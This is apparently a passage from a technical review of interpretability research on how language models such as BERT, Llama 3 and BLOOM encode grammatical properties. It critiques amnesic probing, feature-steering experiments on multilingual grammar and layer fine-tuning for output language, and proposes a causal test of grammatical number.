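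Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of removing a property (p = 0.871). This is weaker evidence than the phrase-boundary result, because with only six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant.

Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy much more for some kinds of words than for others, a difference that an average over all words would not show. In a second version of the experiment, where BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the 12 tags reduced accuracy from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns.

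A property may not matter most in the layer where it is easiest to decode. When words were masked, probes could decode part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing it hurt word prediction most around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last.

### Can removal damage other information?

The strongest objection to amnesic probing is that it can remove much more than the property being tested. Removing dependency labels took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, which leaves very little information of any kind. Removing 738 random directions reduced word prediction accuracy to 12.3%, close to the 7.1% after removing dependency labels. When the words were hidden, INLP nominally removed 820 directions, more than BERT has. Accuracy was 4.67% after both this removal and the random one, which by the paper's own criterion is no evidence that BERT used dependency labels.

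Elazar and colleagues checked whether removing a label had also removed other information. They gave the model the correct labels again and retrained its output step, reasoning that accuracy should recover if only the label was missing. Accuracy recovered to 97% for the 12 parts of speech but only 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had removed other information too.

The best reply is to remove the information more precisely. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, mean projection and LEACE in three cases. In two of them, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results gave no evidence that the model uses the information. This never happened with mean projection or LEACE. Restoring the correct labels also worked better with these two methods in all three cases. The paper recommends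 starting with mean projection because it is more efficient.

Even LEACE can't separate properties that overlap. If most plural subjects in a treebank are people, the average difference between singular and plural vectors also partly reflects whether the subject is a person, so erasing number weakens that information too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a variant, SPLINCE, that preserves the vectors' covariance with a second label the researcher chooses. A simpler precaution is to fit the direction on data where the two properties are balanced.

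Recovery in later layers can instead make a property look less important than it is. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. When they removed it from the second half of the model, the probes lost 17 to 46 points.

### Grammatical features shared by 23 languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) used interventions to test whether languages share an encoding of number, gender and tense. It studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages.

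They first trained a sparse autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction v and a strength f that is zero for most tokens. Changing one strength from f to f* adds (f* − f)v to the hidden state, so it is a form of steering.

For each language and grammatical concept, they also trained a linear probe and estimated which 32 features affected its score most. For the same concept, languages shared up to half of these features. Different concepts, such as past tense and feminine gender, shared 13.9% on average. The two figures aren't calculated in exactly the same way, but they suggest that the overlap between languages isn't just due to a few features that affect every probe.

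They then removed features and tested the probes again. In Llama 3, removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced average probe accuracy to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64%. They conclude that language models learn to rely on shared representations. But this experiment changes the hidden states and measures the probe's output, so it shows which features the probe relies on, not whether the model's later layers use them.

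In a second experiment, Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish while the researchers set a single feature to an unusually high or low value. They checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. Setting one feature was often enough to produce the expected change, though for some concepts it often wasn't. Other grammatical properties rarely changed, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

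This is good evidence that one feature can influence grammar in several languages. It's weaker evidence that the unmodified model relies on that feature, because the researchers picked the features by hand, chose the strengths that worked best, and usually had to push the features beyond their values in ordinary text. Some settings produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on what the model wrote, which is another reason not to treat the first experiment as evidence that the model uses a feature.

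### Changing the output language

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) also edited features inside running models, but they did so to change which language a model writes. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They then used a cross-layer transcoder to approximate each model's feed-forward steps with features that can affect several later layers.

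In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were active in many languages, while those in the first and last layers were more language-specific. A model trained without any English had the same pattern, so shared middle layers don't depend on English as a pivot.

The intervention set one language's late-layer features to zero and added another's at the strengths measured on a translated prompt. The expected word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or trying a range of strengths. The main results don't include a success rate, so we can't tell how reliable the method is.

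Their definition of a language's features also needs checking. A feature counts as French if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French, so it could count as both French and English only if those sequences were split evenly between the two languages. Yet they report that 77% to 84% of other languages' features are also English features, which is practically impossible under this definition. Either the definition or the calculation must differ from what they describe.

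They used a similar method to correct wrong answers. The model trained on 90% English gave the wrong answer to an Arabic prompt asking for the opposite of "men", and adding features related to men and women produced the right one. They tried strengths from 1 to 30 while suppressing features that copied "men" from the prompt. With so many combinations, some unrelated features might also work, so the same search should be run on random features as a control.

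### Retraining the last layers

*LinguaMap* changes the model's parameters instead. It concludes that the last layers control the output language, so it fine-tunes only the last layer of BLOOM-7.1B and the last two of Qwen3-32B, using 2,000 examples based on business questions. As a control, it fine-tunes randomly chosen layers.

The table gives results for multiple-choice questions on other subjects, with the instructions in English and the question in the language the model was supposed to use.

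| Model | Layers trained | Answers in the intended language (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 8.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | all | 99.9 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | last two | 99.6 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | random | 98.3 | 1.7 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | none | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | all | 99.9 | 33.7 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | last one | 98.7 | 21.1 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | random | 55.6 | 0.0 |

Training the last layers is an efficient way to make these models answer in the intended language. But it doesn't show that the original models controlled the output language in those layers, because fine-tuning can create a new mechanism.

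The random control doesn't settle this. In Qwen3-32B, training random layers also brought the share of answers in the intended language to 98.3%, so on this test the last layers weren't necessary. But the models trained on random layers gave almost no correct answers, while guessing among four options would get 25%, so something probably went wrong in their training. A better control would train one early or middle layer, with a learning rate chosen to keep the model working.

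*LinguaMap* also reports that hidden states in the middle layers were just as similar across languages after training as before, and offers this as evidence that the change was confined to the last layers. This result was guaranteed because the earlier layers were frozen, so they compute exactly the same hidden states as before for the same prompt.

### A test for BLOOM-1.7B and Qwen2

None of these intervention experiments edited hidden states in BLOOM-1.7B or Qwen2. The following test would show whether BLOOM-1.7B uses grammatical number to choose a verb, and whether it does so in the same way in different languages:

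1. Take English and Spanish sentences from MultiBLiMP in which the subject comes before the verb, and keep those the model gets right.
2. At each layer, find the direction between the average hidden states for singular and plural subjects, using the token just before the verb. Fit it on different nouns and verbs from those in the test sentences.
3. In the test sentences, replace the component along this direction with the average value for the opposite number.
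4. Measure how far the model's preference shifts towards the verb form for that number, and compare the shift with the effect of a random change of the same size.
5. Check that the model's choice of tense stays about the same.
6. Repeat the test in Spanish with the English direction.

If the English direction changes English verbs but not Spanish ones, the model uses grammatical number in English but may encode it differently in Spanish. If it changes verbs in both, the model can use the same direction in both languages, which is stronger evidence of a shared encoding than probe transfer alone. The same test would work on Qwen2-1.5B, but the researcher would have to find its directions separately.
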